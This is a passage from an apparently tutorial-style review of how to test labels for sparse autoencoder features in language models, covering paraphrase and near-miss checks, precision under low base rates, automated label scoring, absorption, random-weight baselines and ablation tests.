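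One feature was strongly active on worked solutions written in the first person, such as one that begins by planning what to examine and solves a subtraction problem about stickers. It was also strongly active on an account of someone who "comprehensively stocked the break room" before organizing some cables. It was almost inactive on a version of the sticker problem that gave the same subtraction without "I" or "first". In Gemini's interpretation, the feature responds to a style of writing in which "I" appears with words like "first" and "effectively".

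In the main configurations, Gemini judged none of the 248 features it examined to be a reasoning feature, and it reached the same verdict on another 126 in the appendices. (One appendix gives 153 as the total for the main experiments and doesn't explain the difference.)

A single valid counterexample disproves the claim that a feature fires only on reasoning, but it doesn't show how often the feature fires on other text, because Gemini wrote each counterexample specifically to trigger it. Repeated attempts also make failures easier to find. If a feature failed to fire on just 6% of paraphrases, 50 attempts would still produce at least three such paraphrases 58% of the time. In practice, about three-quarters of the features with available figures needed no more than two rounds. For those features, at least three in ten of Gemini's attempts at each kind of text must have succeeded, so these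 failures were easy to produce.

The paraphrase results are weaker evidence than the counterexamples because they lack a baseline. In tests by Huang and colleagues, rewording stopped the rarer features from activating more than a third of the time, so a feature that fails to activate on three paraphrases out of ten may be normal. The choice of passages is also a problem, because the feature's highest activations depend partly on exact wording and almost any rewrite would reduce them. Paraphrasing passages for some undisputed features in the same way, and measuring how often those features stop activating, would provide the baseline.

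The texts may also lack the property that Gemini assigned to them. One paraphrase of a multiplication passage is mostly praise for shortcuts such as powers of ten and shows no calculation, so it may have dropped the reasoning as well as the original wording. One supposed counterexample describes a plan for packing fragile china, which some people would call reasoning. Someone who hasn't seen the activations should label these texts, as with the original prompts.

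### When the cue is part of the concept

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect features for cue words. They write the model's state during reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that recurs in reasoning text, such as "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The rest of the reasoning, $g$, varies between texts and spreads at random over many other directions, with overall strength $b$. An autoencoder with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of activation minimizes its loss by reducing every component by $\lambda/2$ and setting any component smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

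Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1, there are 100 other directions, and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The cue's component shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The other components have a typical size of 0.1, so most of them fall below the cutoff of 0.2 and become zero. Measured by squared length, the autoencoder keeps 64% of the cue and about 1% of everything else.

This model explains how an autoencoder could learn a feature for a cue but lose the reasoning, but the result depends on the assumption that only the cue has a fixed direction. If all reasoning shared a direction too, the autoencoder could keep it just as easily. Ma and colleagues use the model only to motivate their experiments.

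They also concede that cues can be a genuine part of how people express reasoning, which is the best reply to those experiments. The same is true of urgency. People write "urgently" because something is urgent, so a feature for urgency should respond to the word, and firing on it in an unrelated text wouldn't prove the label wrong. In the calm prompt about the nurse, her call to the doctor is urgent even though the request to check the scene isn't, so a feature for any mention of urgency should fire there.

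The two readings make different predictions:

| Prompt | If the feature detects the word | If it responds to urgency |
|---|---|---|
| "urgently" in an urgent request | Fires | Fires |
| "urgently" in a list of adverbs | Fires | Silent or weaker |
| The nurse shouts for a doctor before it is too late | Silent | Fires, if it covers urgency in stories |
| "I need this before my flight leaves" | Silent | Fires |

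The last two rows provide the best evidence, because a feature that only detects the word shouldn't fire there. In the invented results, the feature fired on only 5 of the 25 urgent requests without the word, and the 95% Wilson interval for its true rate is 9% to 39%. That is low for an urgency feature. But if those 25 prompts also avoided "immediately" and "as soon as possible", a feature for a whole family of urgent words could have produced the same counts. The feature could also respond strongly to the word and weakly to urgency without it. Ma and colleagues say their tests of reasoning features don't rule out such mixtures.

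Features with almost the same label can respond to different properties of the prompt. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined two features of a Llama model whose automatic labels both referred to mentions of coffee. One, in a late layer, responded to the letters "coff" and also fired on "coffin". The other, in a middle layer, fired on "espresso" as well as "coffee", and its activation rose as sentences became more closely related to coffee. It missed some related words, such as "portafilter", but fired on German and Japanese translations of the same passage. The Japanese result is more convincing because the German text shares words such as "Cappuccino" with the English. Ronge and colleagues tested only a few texts, which is enough to show that a label is wrong but not to estimate how often a better one would fail.

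### A sequence of checks

Before the researcher calls her unit an urgency feature, she can run four checks on new prompts, keeping the threshold and the choice of which tokens to count fixed as before.

1. **Near misses.** She writes calm requests that resemble the urgent ones in topic, form or spelling, including some about "insurgents" or a "resurgent" market, which contain the letters of "urgent". The feature should rarely fire. A non-significant difference from other calm prompts isn't enough to show this, so she should look at the rate itself. If the feature fires on none of 40 near misses, a true rate above about 7% is unlikely.

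2. **Paraphrases.** She expresses the same urgency in as many ways as she can without the suspected word, through deadlines, consequences or other words for hurry. She rewrites calm requests to the same extent and compares the two firing rates. A feature for urgency should fire much more often on the urgent paraphrases.

3. **Cue-only prompts.** She uses the word where nothing is urgent, with the calm context first, and puts a neutral word in the same place in a matching set of prompts. If the feature fires only on the suspected word, and it also failed the second check, the label should name the word. If it passed the second check, the word may be one of several signs of urgency that it responds to.

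4. **Other languages and formats.** She tries the German "dringend", a form with the line "Priority: high", and a text message. Firing on these is good evidence against a detector for one English word, provided that she compares them with calm texts in the same language and format.

A researcher who keeps the label only if the feature passes all four checks needs no correction for multiple tests, because she would accept a wrong label only if the feature also passed the check it should fail. She does need a correction if she would accept the label after any single success. If the result of a check leads her to a new label, such as "the word 'urgently'", she needs to test that label on a fresh set of held-out prompts.

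A feature can fail the last check without being a word detector. The dictionary may have separate features for urgency in English and in German, or the model may not recognize "Priority: high" as urgent. If the feature passed the first three checks but doesn't activate on German text, "urgency in English requests" is a reasonable label.

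## Measuring how well the feature tracks the property

A feature responds to urgency if it fires more often on urgent prompts than on similar calm ones. To detect urgency, it must also fire on most urgent prompts and few others. If a feature fires on 30% of urgent prompts and 20% of calm ones, a large enough study will give a tiny p-value, but anyone using the feature to find urgent prompts would miss 70% of them.

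In the invented example, the sensitivity is 85% and the false-firing rate is 20%. A good detector also fires mainly on prompts that have the property. The feature fired on 21 of the 40 prompts, and 17 of those 21 were urgent, so 81% of its firings were correct. Many papers call this share precision, and call sensitivity recall. The precision is high partly because the researcher made half of her prompts urgent.

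### When the property is rare

Suppose 1% of 10,000 incoming messages are urgent. The feature has a sensitivity of 85%, so it fires on 85 of the 100 urgent messages. Its false-firing rate is 20%, so it also fires on 1,980 of the other 9,900. Only 85 of its 2,065 firings, or about 4%, are on urgent messages.

Bayes' rule does the same calculation for any rates. If $b$ is the base rate, the share of prompts with the property, $s$ is the sensitivity and $r$ is the false-firing rate, then

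$$\text{share of firings that are correct} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,r}.$$

With a sensitivity of 85%, this gives:

| Urgent prompts | Correct firings if $r$ is 20% | Correct firings if $r$ is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 99% |
| 10% | 32% | 95% |
| 1% | 4% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 15% |

The 20% false-firing rate comes from non-urgent requests for help with a document, which share almost all their words with the urgent ones. Most ordinary text contains no such request, so the feature's false-firing rate on it may be much lower. If that rate is 0.5% and 1% of messages are urgent, 63% of the firings are correct.

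The researcher needs the rate from matched pairs to claim that urgency, rather than the request itself, makes the feature fire. To claim that a message is probably urgent when the feature fires, she needs the rate on a random sample of the kind of messages she plans to apply the feature to.

Measuring a low firing rate precisely takes many prompts. If the feature fires on 5 of 1,000 ordinary messages, the 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from 0.2% to 1.2%. Even if the sensitivity is exactly 85%, the share of firings that are correct could then be anywhere from about 42% to 80%.

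The sensitivity may not carry over to real messages either, since all 20 urgent prompts contained "urgently". In the two-by-two test, the feature fired on 84% of urgent requests with the word and 20% of those without it. If one in five urgent messages contains the word, the sensitivity is $0.2 \times 84\% + 0.8 \times 20\%$, or about 33%, and the share of firings that are correct drops from 63% to 40%.

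She can also measure that share directly by having a second person label, say, 200 messages on which the feature fired, mixed with others on which it didn't so that the labeller can't guess which are which. Finding the misses is much slower. At a sensitivity of 85% and a false-firing rate of 0.5%, the feature doesn't fire on about 9,866 of the 10,000 messages. Only 15 of those are urgent, so she would have to read roughly 660 to find one miss.

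### What a good label score leaves out

Most people who label features never look for misses, which are prompts that have the property but don't activate the feature. They read the top-activating examples, the passages on which the feature is most active, and these can't include a miss. A feature that fires only on the word "urgently" could have the same top examples as one that fires on every urgent message.

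Automated scoring tests a feature's label on other passages. EleutherAI, a research organisation, described two such methods in July 2024, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) developed them in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In detection, a language model reads the label and a passage and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the model judges whether marked tokens in the passage fit the label. A label that names the right tokens but omits their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

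Both methods measure how well the label predicts the feature's firings. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" covers every firing but also predicts many that don't happen. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" predicts only real firings but misses the ones after "won't".

Scores often fail to penalise labels that are too broad, because the passages where the feature doesn't fire are usually a random sample of text. Paulo and colleagues tested labels on 100 passages where the feature fired and 100 where it didn't. Suppose 1% of all passages are urgent, and a feature fires on 10% of those and on nothing else. With the label "urgency", a perfect scorer would be right about all 100 passages where the feature fired. Only about one of the other 100 would be urgent, and the scorer would wrongly predict that the feature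 fired on it. The scorer's accuracy would be about 99.5%, although the feature misses 90% of urgent passages.

EleutherAI concedes that random counterexamples are a weak test, and suggests adding passages that activate features with similar decoder directions. Delisle and Tan tested labels on up to 50 of these harder passages per feature, as well as 50 random ones. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* checked for overly broad labels using features whose correct description was a known text pattern. About half of the automatic labels were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

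The choice of examples affects the labels as well as the scores. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written only from top-activating examples were better for ruling out passages where the feature is inactive, but missed more of the passages where it activates weakly. Scoring those labels only on top-activating examples would make them look better than they are.

A high score can come from how the test was built. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features. In 91% of the passages where a feature fired, the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that did not use the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect items) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language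 models that were given the label.

The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code. With randomly placed marks on the silent passages, the rule still reached 0.880. The language models showed little sign of having used the shortcut, although only 16 items per model could have revealed it. Researchers can guard against the problem by scoring shuffled labels on the same items, since a score means little unless the real label clearly beats a label from another feature. They should also keep the procedure fixed when comparing features, because *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in these scores to choices in the scoring pipeline.

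### Looking for misses without a label

When a feature stays silent on a text that fits its label, either the label is wrong or the feature is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the label:

1. Collect 15 short passages on which the feature fires, ten of them from its strongest activations.
2. Show them to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
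3. Count how many of the ten make the feature fire.

In early trials, adding an automatic label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

In dictionaries with about 65,000 features, trained on a Gemma 2 model, features fired on an average of 92% to 94% of new texts. In dictionaries with a million features, the average was 85% to 87%. The average also fell as the number of features grew in smaller dictionaries of seven designs, and the decline remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often features fire.

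Features with excellent label scores could still miss many texts. In one large dictionary, 1,347 features scored at least 0.9, but 82 of them fired on five or fewer of their ten new texts, and 23 fired on two or fewer. Ten texts give only a rough estimate for each feature, but chance doesn't explain all 82. If every feature had a true rate of 85% and the texts were independent, only about 13 would fire on five or fewer.

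The new texts might have failed because they weren't similar enough to the original examples. To check, people compared 102 texts with a feature's original examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did activate it. The Wilson interval for the 83% runs from 64% to 93%, so the two rates could still differ moderately. But they rated only one of the 62 failures "unrelated", so bad writing by GPT-4.1-mini is unlikely to account for most of them. A feature might also respond to a detail that people don't notice. It would then be narrower than it looks, and any label based on what people see in the examples would predict activations that don't occur.

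Tian and colleagues' results exclude features that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens and features that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. This removed 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger one, so the two averages cover rather different selections of features.

These percentages also don't measure sensitivity to a property the researcher has in mind. A feature that fires only on the word "urgently" could score close to 100%, because the generated texts would probably contain the word too. To learn how often the feature fires on urgent requests, she has to start with a set of urgent requests and count how many activate it.

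### When another feature takes over

A feature can miss a prompt because a more specific feature fires in its place, which researchers call absorption. The standard example is a feature for words that start with "s" that fires on most of them but not on "short", which has its own feature. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes how a common benchmark scores absorption. If a concept's main feature fires in seven of ten cases and other features fire instead in the other three, the main feature's sensitivity is 70% and the absorption score is 30%.

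Training rewards this arrangement. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a proof by Chanin and colleagues, which uses a general concept with direction $w_1$ and a specific one with direction $w_2$. The directions are at right angles and have length 1, and the specific concept occurs only together with the general one. When both occur, the state is $w_1 + w_2$, and the autoencoder can rebuild it in two ways:

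| Active features | Number active | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| One for $w_1$ and one for $w_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| One for the combination $w_1 + w_2$ | 1 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct the state perfectly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. The total is $\sqrt{2}$ because $w_1 + w_2$ has that length, assuming that each feature's direction has length 1. In the urgency example, a feature for medical emergencies could absorb the urgency in messages about chest pain, and the general feature would not activate on some of the most urgent messages.

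*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also describes a direct test on the word "short". Removing one feature lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while removing any other feature changed it by at most 0.5. The effect disappeared when the experimenters removed the letter's direction from that feature. This is good evidence of absorption, but only for one feature in one dictionary.

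Absorption probably doesn't explain most misses. When Bolik and colleagues added adjectives to a noun, many of the noun's features switched off. If more specific features had absorbed them, fewer should have switched off in Matryoshka autoencoders, whose training aims to prevent absorption, but the losses were similar. Many of the lost features had been active on the noun at earlier layers, and about 80% of those now had pre-activations close to zero on the noun. They seem to have fallen below the activation threshold without strong evidence against them.

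The opposite replacement is possible too, with one general feature standing in for several specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this pays. Suppose $k$ related concepts occur together, each differing from the shared direction by an amount $\alpha$, and each active feature costs $\lambda$. Using a feature for every concept costs $\lambda k$. Using only the shared one costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

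$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty must exceed 2 for two concepts but only about 1.33 for four. The formula compares only these two extremes, and some of the autoencoders that Zhang and colleagues trained on artificial data kept a mixture of general and specific features. A researcher looking for a feature for urgent legal requests may therefore find only a feature for urgency, whose activations on urgent medical requests will look like false positives.

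To look for absorption, she can list the features that fire on the urgent prompts her feature missed but not on their plain versions. She then tests on new prompts whether her feature or any of the listed ones fires. This group will have a higher sensitivity than the original feature alone, but also a higher false-firing rate, because each added feature sometimes fires on prompts that aren't urgent.

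### When TopK leaves no slot

In a TopK autoencoder, a feature can also miss a prompt because $k$ other features are more strongly active. Huang and colleagues measured how far each active feature was above the cutoff for the top $k$ on a text, then checked whether it stayed active on a paraphrase. They sorted about 38,000 activations into eight equal groups by distance from the cutoff. In the closest group, 94% disappeared on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the farthest.

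More slots didn't help. Huang and colleagues varied $k$ and the width of the dictionary separately, and recorded how often the rarer features survived a paraphrase:

| $k$ | Survived | Width | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 3,072 | 57.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 6,144 | 58.9% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 12,288 | 57.0% |

The proposed explanation is that features near the cutoff are closer together when $k$ is large, so a small change in wording can reorder them. With $k = 128$, the gap between the last feature included and the first one excluded was below 0.01 on 54% of texts, compared with 10% with $k = 32$.

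Part of the decline may come from including lower-ranked features in the average when $k$ is larger. A feature ranked 120th is active and easily lost when $k$ is 128, but it isn't active when $k$ is 32, so it can't be counted as lost. The falling percentages therefore don't show that a feature ranked 10th becomes less reliable as $k$ increases.

Tian and colleagues found nearly the reverse: sensitivity fell in wider dictionaries and rose with the number of active features. But the two studies measured different things. Tian and colleagues read activations token by token, and most of the large dictionaries they tested used JumpReLU, which doesn't fix the number of active features. Huang and colleagues averaged a text's internal states before running the encoder, which can give quite different activations, as in the example with pre-activations 2 and −4. Neither result is a safe guide to other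 types of dictionary, but a researcher can measure sensitivity in her own with a few hundred prompts.

A researcher using a TopK autoencoder can find out why a feature did not fire on a particular prompt by checking its pre-activation and rank at each counted token. If $k$ is 64 and the feature has a positive pre-activation ranked 70th, it was excluded because too many other features had larger pre-activations. If its pre-activation is negative at every counted token, a larger $k$ would not have made it fire.

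### Showing that a feature doesn't respond

Sometimes the researcher wants to show that a feature does *not* respond to a property, for instance that politeness doesn't affect an urgency feature. A large p-value isn't enough, because a small study will usually produce one whether or not there is an effect.

If the feature should not fire on prompts with the property, a researcher can test many such prompts and count how often it does. Suppose it fires on none of 60 independent polite requests. If its true firing rate were 5%, the probability of no firings would be $0.95^{60}$, or about 4.6%, so she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. To get the limit below 1%, she would need about 300 prompts with no firings. Related prompts weaken the claim. If the 60 came from 12 templates, and all the prompts from a template always gave the same result, she would have only 12 independent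 observations and a limit of about 22%.

She should also run some passages known to activate the feature through the same code, because a wrong layer or a misplaced mask would also make the feature appear inactive on 60 prompts.

Many features fire occasionally on all kinds of prompts, so the claim is often that the property makes no important difference to the firing rate. Equivalence testing can support this claim by reversing the null hypothesis. The researcher decides in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 percentage points, and the null hypothesis becomes that the true difference is at least that large in either direction. She can reject it at the 0.05 level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5 points. The interval is 90% because the method runs two one-sided tests, one for each limit, at 5% each. Suppose the feature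 fires only on the polite prompt in one of 20 pairs and only on the plain prompt in another. The McNemar p-value is 1, but the interval runs from about −12 to 12 points, so the researcher can't rule out a difference that matters. If the feature instead fires only on the polite prompt in 8 of 200 pairs and only on the plain prompt in 6, the interval is about −2 to 4 points, and she can claim that politeness changes the firing rate by less than 5 points.

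## What a significant response does not show about the model

If the urgency feature passes every check so far, including on held-out prompts, the researcher knows how it behaves on prompts. She still doesn't know whether the model uses the feature, or whether the feature reflects anything the model learned in training. Reading more activations from the same model and dictionary won't answer either question.

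### Features from an untrained model

A null model is a copy of the system that lacks whatever the claim is about. If the claim is that training gave the model a representation of urgency, the obvious null model is a copy with random weights. If the same procedure finds equally good features in that copy, finding them in the trained model is poor evidence that the model learned them.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on each trained model and on four altered versions of it. The versions differ partly in how they treat the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that first represent each token inside the model:

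| Version | What stays the same | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| Re-randomised | The mean and variance of each set of weights | All weights, including the embeddings |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, plus the trained input and output embeddings | All other weights |
| Step 0 | The architecture | All weights, as they were before training |
| Noise control | All weights after the embeddings | Each token's embedding, drawn afresh every time the token occurs |

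Heap and colleagues used a large Llama model to label 100 features from each autoencoder, then scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained version and the three versions with random weights overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

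The noise control suggests why random weights do so well. In an untrained model, "urgently" still starts out as the same list of numbers (its embedding) each time, and the random weights don't change between prompts, so the word affects the model's state in a recognisable way. An autoencoder trained on enough text can learn a feature for that effect. In the noise control, the weights are trained but no token has a consistent embedding, so there is little consistent pattern for a feature to represent.

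If the researcher ran her 20 pairs through an untrained model and its dictionary had a feature for the word "urgently", the feature would fire on only the urgent prompt in all 20 pairs. The exact McNemar p-value would be about 0.000002, which is below the Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 features. The test would correctly detect that the feature responds to the difference between the prompts, and the feature would do so again on new pairs of the same design, even though the model has never learned anything about urgency or English.

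Heap and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Suppose a state is a sum of a few ingredients out of many, $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists how much of each ingredient is present (mostly zero) and $D$ holds each ingredient's direction. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

Multiplication leaves the components of $z$ unchanged and only gives them new directions, so an autoencoder may still be able to separate them. Real layers do more than multiply, and in some small experiments random networks seemed to make their input even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve the sparse structure of text or add to it.

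The features did differ between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens in its top examples. The spread grew from early layers to late ones in trained models but stayed low in the random models, so most of the random models' features responded to one token or a handful. Such features probably get high fuzzing scores easily, which helps to hide the difference in the average score.

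Heap and colleagues argue against treating a high average score as proof of learning. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones, and they point to earlier work on chess games in which trained transformers gave much better features.

The checks for word detectors therefore help here too, because an untrained model could easily supply a feature for "urgently" but would have more trouble supplying one that fires on "my flight leaves in an hour" and "the court closes at noon" but not on calm requests that mention flights and courts. To test this directly, the researcher can train an autoencoder on a randomised copy of her model, search it with the same prompts, and test the best feature on the same held-out set. Trained embeddings tend to place related words such as "urgent" and "immediately" near each other, so a copy that keeps them has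 already learned something about urgency. If the original model's feature did better than that copy's, this would be evidence that the later layers contribute.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They used three baselines, with the same training text and settings as the fully trained version:

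- **Frozen decoder.** Each feature's direction is random and never changes. The encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or higher. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.)
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and never change. Training sets only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

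For BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of a Gemma 2 model, the average results over three training runs were:

| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Detection is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the most useful feature for a concept, such as a person's profession, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether swapping feature activations can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there. Interpretability is measured by automated scoring of the features' labels. The baselines score 0.87 and the fully trained autoencoder 0.90 in the abstract, while the soft-frozen version scores 0.88 in the main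 text.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders, which is too strong. The headline figures for detection and editing come from different baselines, and none of the three baselines does well on every measure. Across two models and three layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variation explained, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs of each version, the remaining comparisons can't establish that the baselines perform as well as full training.

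The interpretability result also means less for a prompt test than it seems to, because a prompt test measures the encoder's output. The two frozen-decoder designs train the encoder fully, so their features fire in learned patterns, whatever directions the decoder assigns to them. The relevant null is the frozen-encoder design, where only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. If a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, 36% of its squared length can come from training. But these learned changes don't seem to explain most of the result. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces that share to at most 10%, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the detection score from 0.66 to 0.64.

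Even a frozen encoder has some features that would pass a prompt test. Suppose urgency shifts the trained model's state in a consistent direction. Random weights will be nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to that direction. The Gemma autoencoders had 73,728 features, each computed from a state of 2,304 numbers. Among that many random directions, the one best aligned with the urgency direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with it. If the shift is large compared with the state's other variation, that feature will fire more often on urgent prompts.

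A feature that responds to urgency because of a lucky draw of its weights, rather than a lucky choice of prompts, will respond to the next 20 pairs as well, so held-out prompts won't expose it. The researcher can correctly conclude that the feature responds to urgency and that the model's state carries information about urgency, but it would be wrong to conclude that the feature is one of the model's own units.

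Korznikov and colleagues tested that last kind of claim on artificial states built from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. They trained four types of autoencoder on these states. All four explained about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A dictionary can therefore rebuild states fairly well even when most of its units don't match the directions that produced them. They present this as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

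### Testing use by ablation

To find out whether the model uses the feature, the researcher can subtract the feature's contribution from the internal state before the later layers run (ablation) and compare the output with the normal one.

Suppose she expects urgency to make the model offer help right away, and scores each prompt by the probability that the reply begins with such an offer. Her feature fires on 17 of the 20 urgent prompts, so removing it can only affect those 17. Removing it lowers the score on 14 of them, which gives a sign-test p-value of 0.013. But almost any change to the model's internal state disturbs the output a little, so she repeats the test with a matched control, a feature with a different label that fires on the same prompts about as strongly. If removing the control lowers the score on 13 of the 17, the first result is very little evidence that urgency itself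 affects the offer.

If removing the feature doesn't change the score, the researcher needs a positive control to show that her test could have detected an effect. She can remove something that ought to matter, such as a direction that strongly affects the probability of an offer, and check that the score falls.

### Enriched features that fail the ablation test

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used both kinds of control to compare response with use, on two layers in each of two Pythia models. In that paper, a feature's concept is a particular next token. The feature's enrichment is that token's frequency right after the feature fires, divided by its frequency in all text. If a token makes up 0.1% of all text but 5% of the tokens that follow a firing, the enrichment is 50. A feature passed if its enrichment was above 4.

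The enrichment test rejected all 16 null features. Each layer had four: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its numbers shuffled, the original direction with added noise, and a feature that almost never fired. This was an easy test, and according to the paper's own appendix, the suite "tests little". Only the noisy version kept much of a real feature, and the noise cut its enrichment from at least 137 to about 1.

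The ablation test was harder to pass. Removing a feature should raise the model's loss, a penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability, and should raise it more where the next token is the feature's concept, $C$, than elsewhere. The score was

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\text{elsewhere}}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}.$$

A feature counted as supported if $S$ was above 1.96 and removing the feature raised the loss on its concept. For example, if removing it raised the loss by 0.30 on the concept and 0.02 elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.08 for the difference, $S$ would be $(0.30 - 0.02)/0.08 = 3.5$.

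Of the 405 enriched features, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. The pass rate for enriched features ranged from 24% to 58% across the four layers. Each enriched feature had up to three controls, with similar firing rates and activations but different concepts. The 0.5% figure uses a majority vote among each feature's controls, and using only the first control raises it to 2%. Enrichment helps predict use by either measure, but more than half of the enriched features failed.

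The 45% also depends on the experimenters' choices. They selected 600 features but left out 191 because their concepts were too rare in the test text. Of those 191, 118 had the same concept, the "send" in "Townsend", which came from a single article. Counting all the untested features as failures would lower the rate to 31%. The experimenters also revised the method after seeing a first result, in which 46% of features and 7% of controls had support. The gap between features and controls was large under both versions, but they didn't fix the final version in advance.

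### A failed ablation test may be insensitive

A feature can fail an ablation test even though the model uses it. Two features may carry the same information, so removing either one changes little. The feature may affect an output that the test doesn't measure. Or the effect may be too small to distinguish from noise.

The positive controls address the last possibility, low sensitivity. For each concept, the experimenters calculated the direction in the state that most increases the score of the concept's token, then removed that direction instead of the feature. In two layers of the smaller Pythia model, the test detected 90% of these removals but supported 40% of the enriched features and none of the matched controls, so low sensitivity can't easily explain all the failures. The 90% may overstate the test's sensitivity to ordinary features, though, because the experimenters chose these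 directions for their strong effect.

The positive controls failed in the larger model. In one layer, removing the direction hurt predictions of the concept *less* than other predictions in 93% of cases. The ablation test still supported 42% of the enriched features in that layer, so the problem may be the controls rather than the test. But without a working positive control, nobody can tell how many of the remaining 58% are false negatives.

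The experimenters also tried the reverse intervention, activating features where they are normally silent to check whether that helped the model predict the concept. Of the 405 features, 65% passed this test, including 100 that had failed the ablation test, and 30% passed neither. The 65% is weaker evidence than the 45% from ablation, because activation had no matched controls and wasn't the planned test. The results still show that whether the model appears to use a feature can depend on the intervention. Adding a feature tests whether later layers can respond to it, while removing it tests whether they depended on it in that text.

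These percentages don't transfer directly to urgency. When a feature's concept is the next token, the output to measure is obvious. Urgency is a property of the prompt, so the researcher has to decide what the model would do differently if it used the feature.

### Why activations don't determine the effect of an intervention

Guo and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating a feature cannot, in general, be inferred from data on activations and outputs, however much data there is. Even if the model is more likely to offer immediate help whenever the feature is strongly active, removing the feature may not make such offers less likely.

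Imagine a state of only two numbers. One prompt gives the state (1, 0) and another gives (3, 0). Three models compute their output from the state in different ways:

| Model's output | At (1, 0) | At (3, 0) | Change if 1 is added to the second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| First number plus 5 times the second | 1 | 3 | +5 |
| First number minus 5 times the second | 1 | 3 | −5 |

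The three models give the same outputs on both prompts, so every correlation, p-value and effect size is the same for all of them. But increasing the second number has no effect on the output of the first model, raises the output of the second and lowers the output of the third. The second number is the same on both prompts, so comparing them gives no information about what it does.

A real state has thousands of numbers, and the researcher's 40 prompts can vary it in at most 39 independent directions at any one token. She can't determine from her data what an intervention does if it pushes the state outside those directions. When Guo and colleagues compared small groups of similar prompts, nearly all of a typical intervention lay outside the directions the prompts had covered.

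With enough varied prompts, the states might cover every direction, and this argument would no longer apply. But a feature could still predict the reply without affecting it. Suppose an urgency feature and a politeness feature always rise and fall together, and only the politeness feature affects the reply. The urgency feature then predicts the reply perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect.

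Because the researcher has the whole network, she can get the missing information from its gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each number in the state changes. Training already relies on this calculation, and it takes one backward pass through the network per prompt. Guo and colleagues multiply the change that the intervention makes to the state, $\Delta(H)$, by the gradient of the output $F$ and average over prompts:

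$$\alpha = \text{average of } \Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H).$$

$\alpha$ is called the intervention attribution. In the middle row of the table, the gradient is (1, 5) and the change is (0, 1), so the attribution is 5, as it should be.

### How well gradients predict the effect

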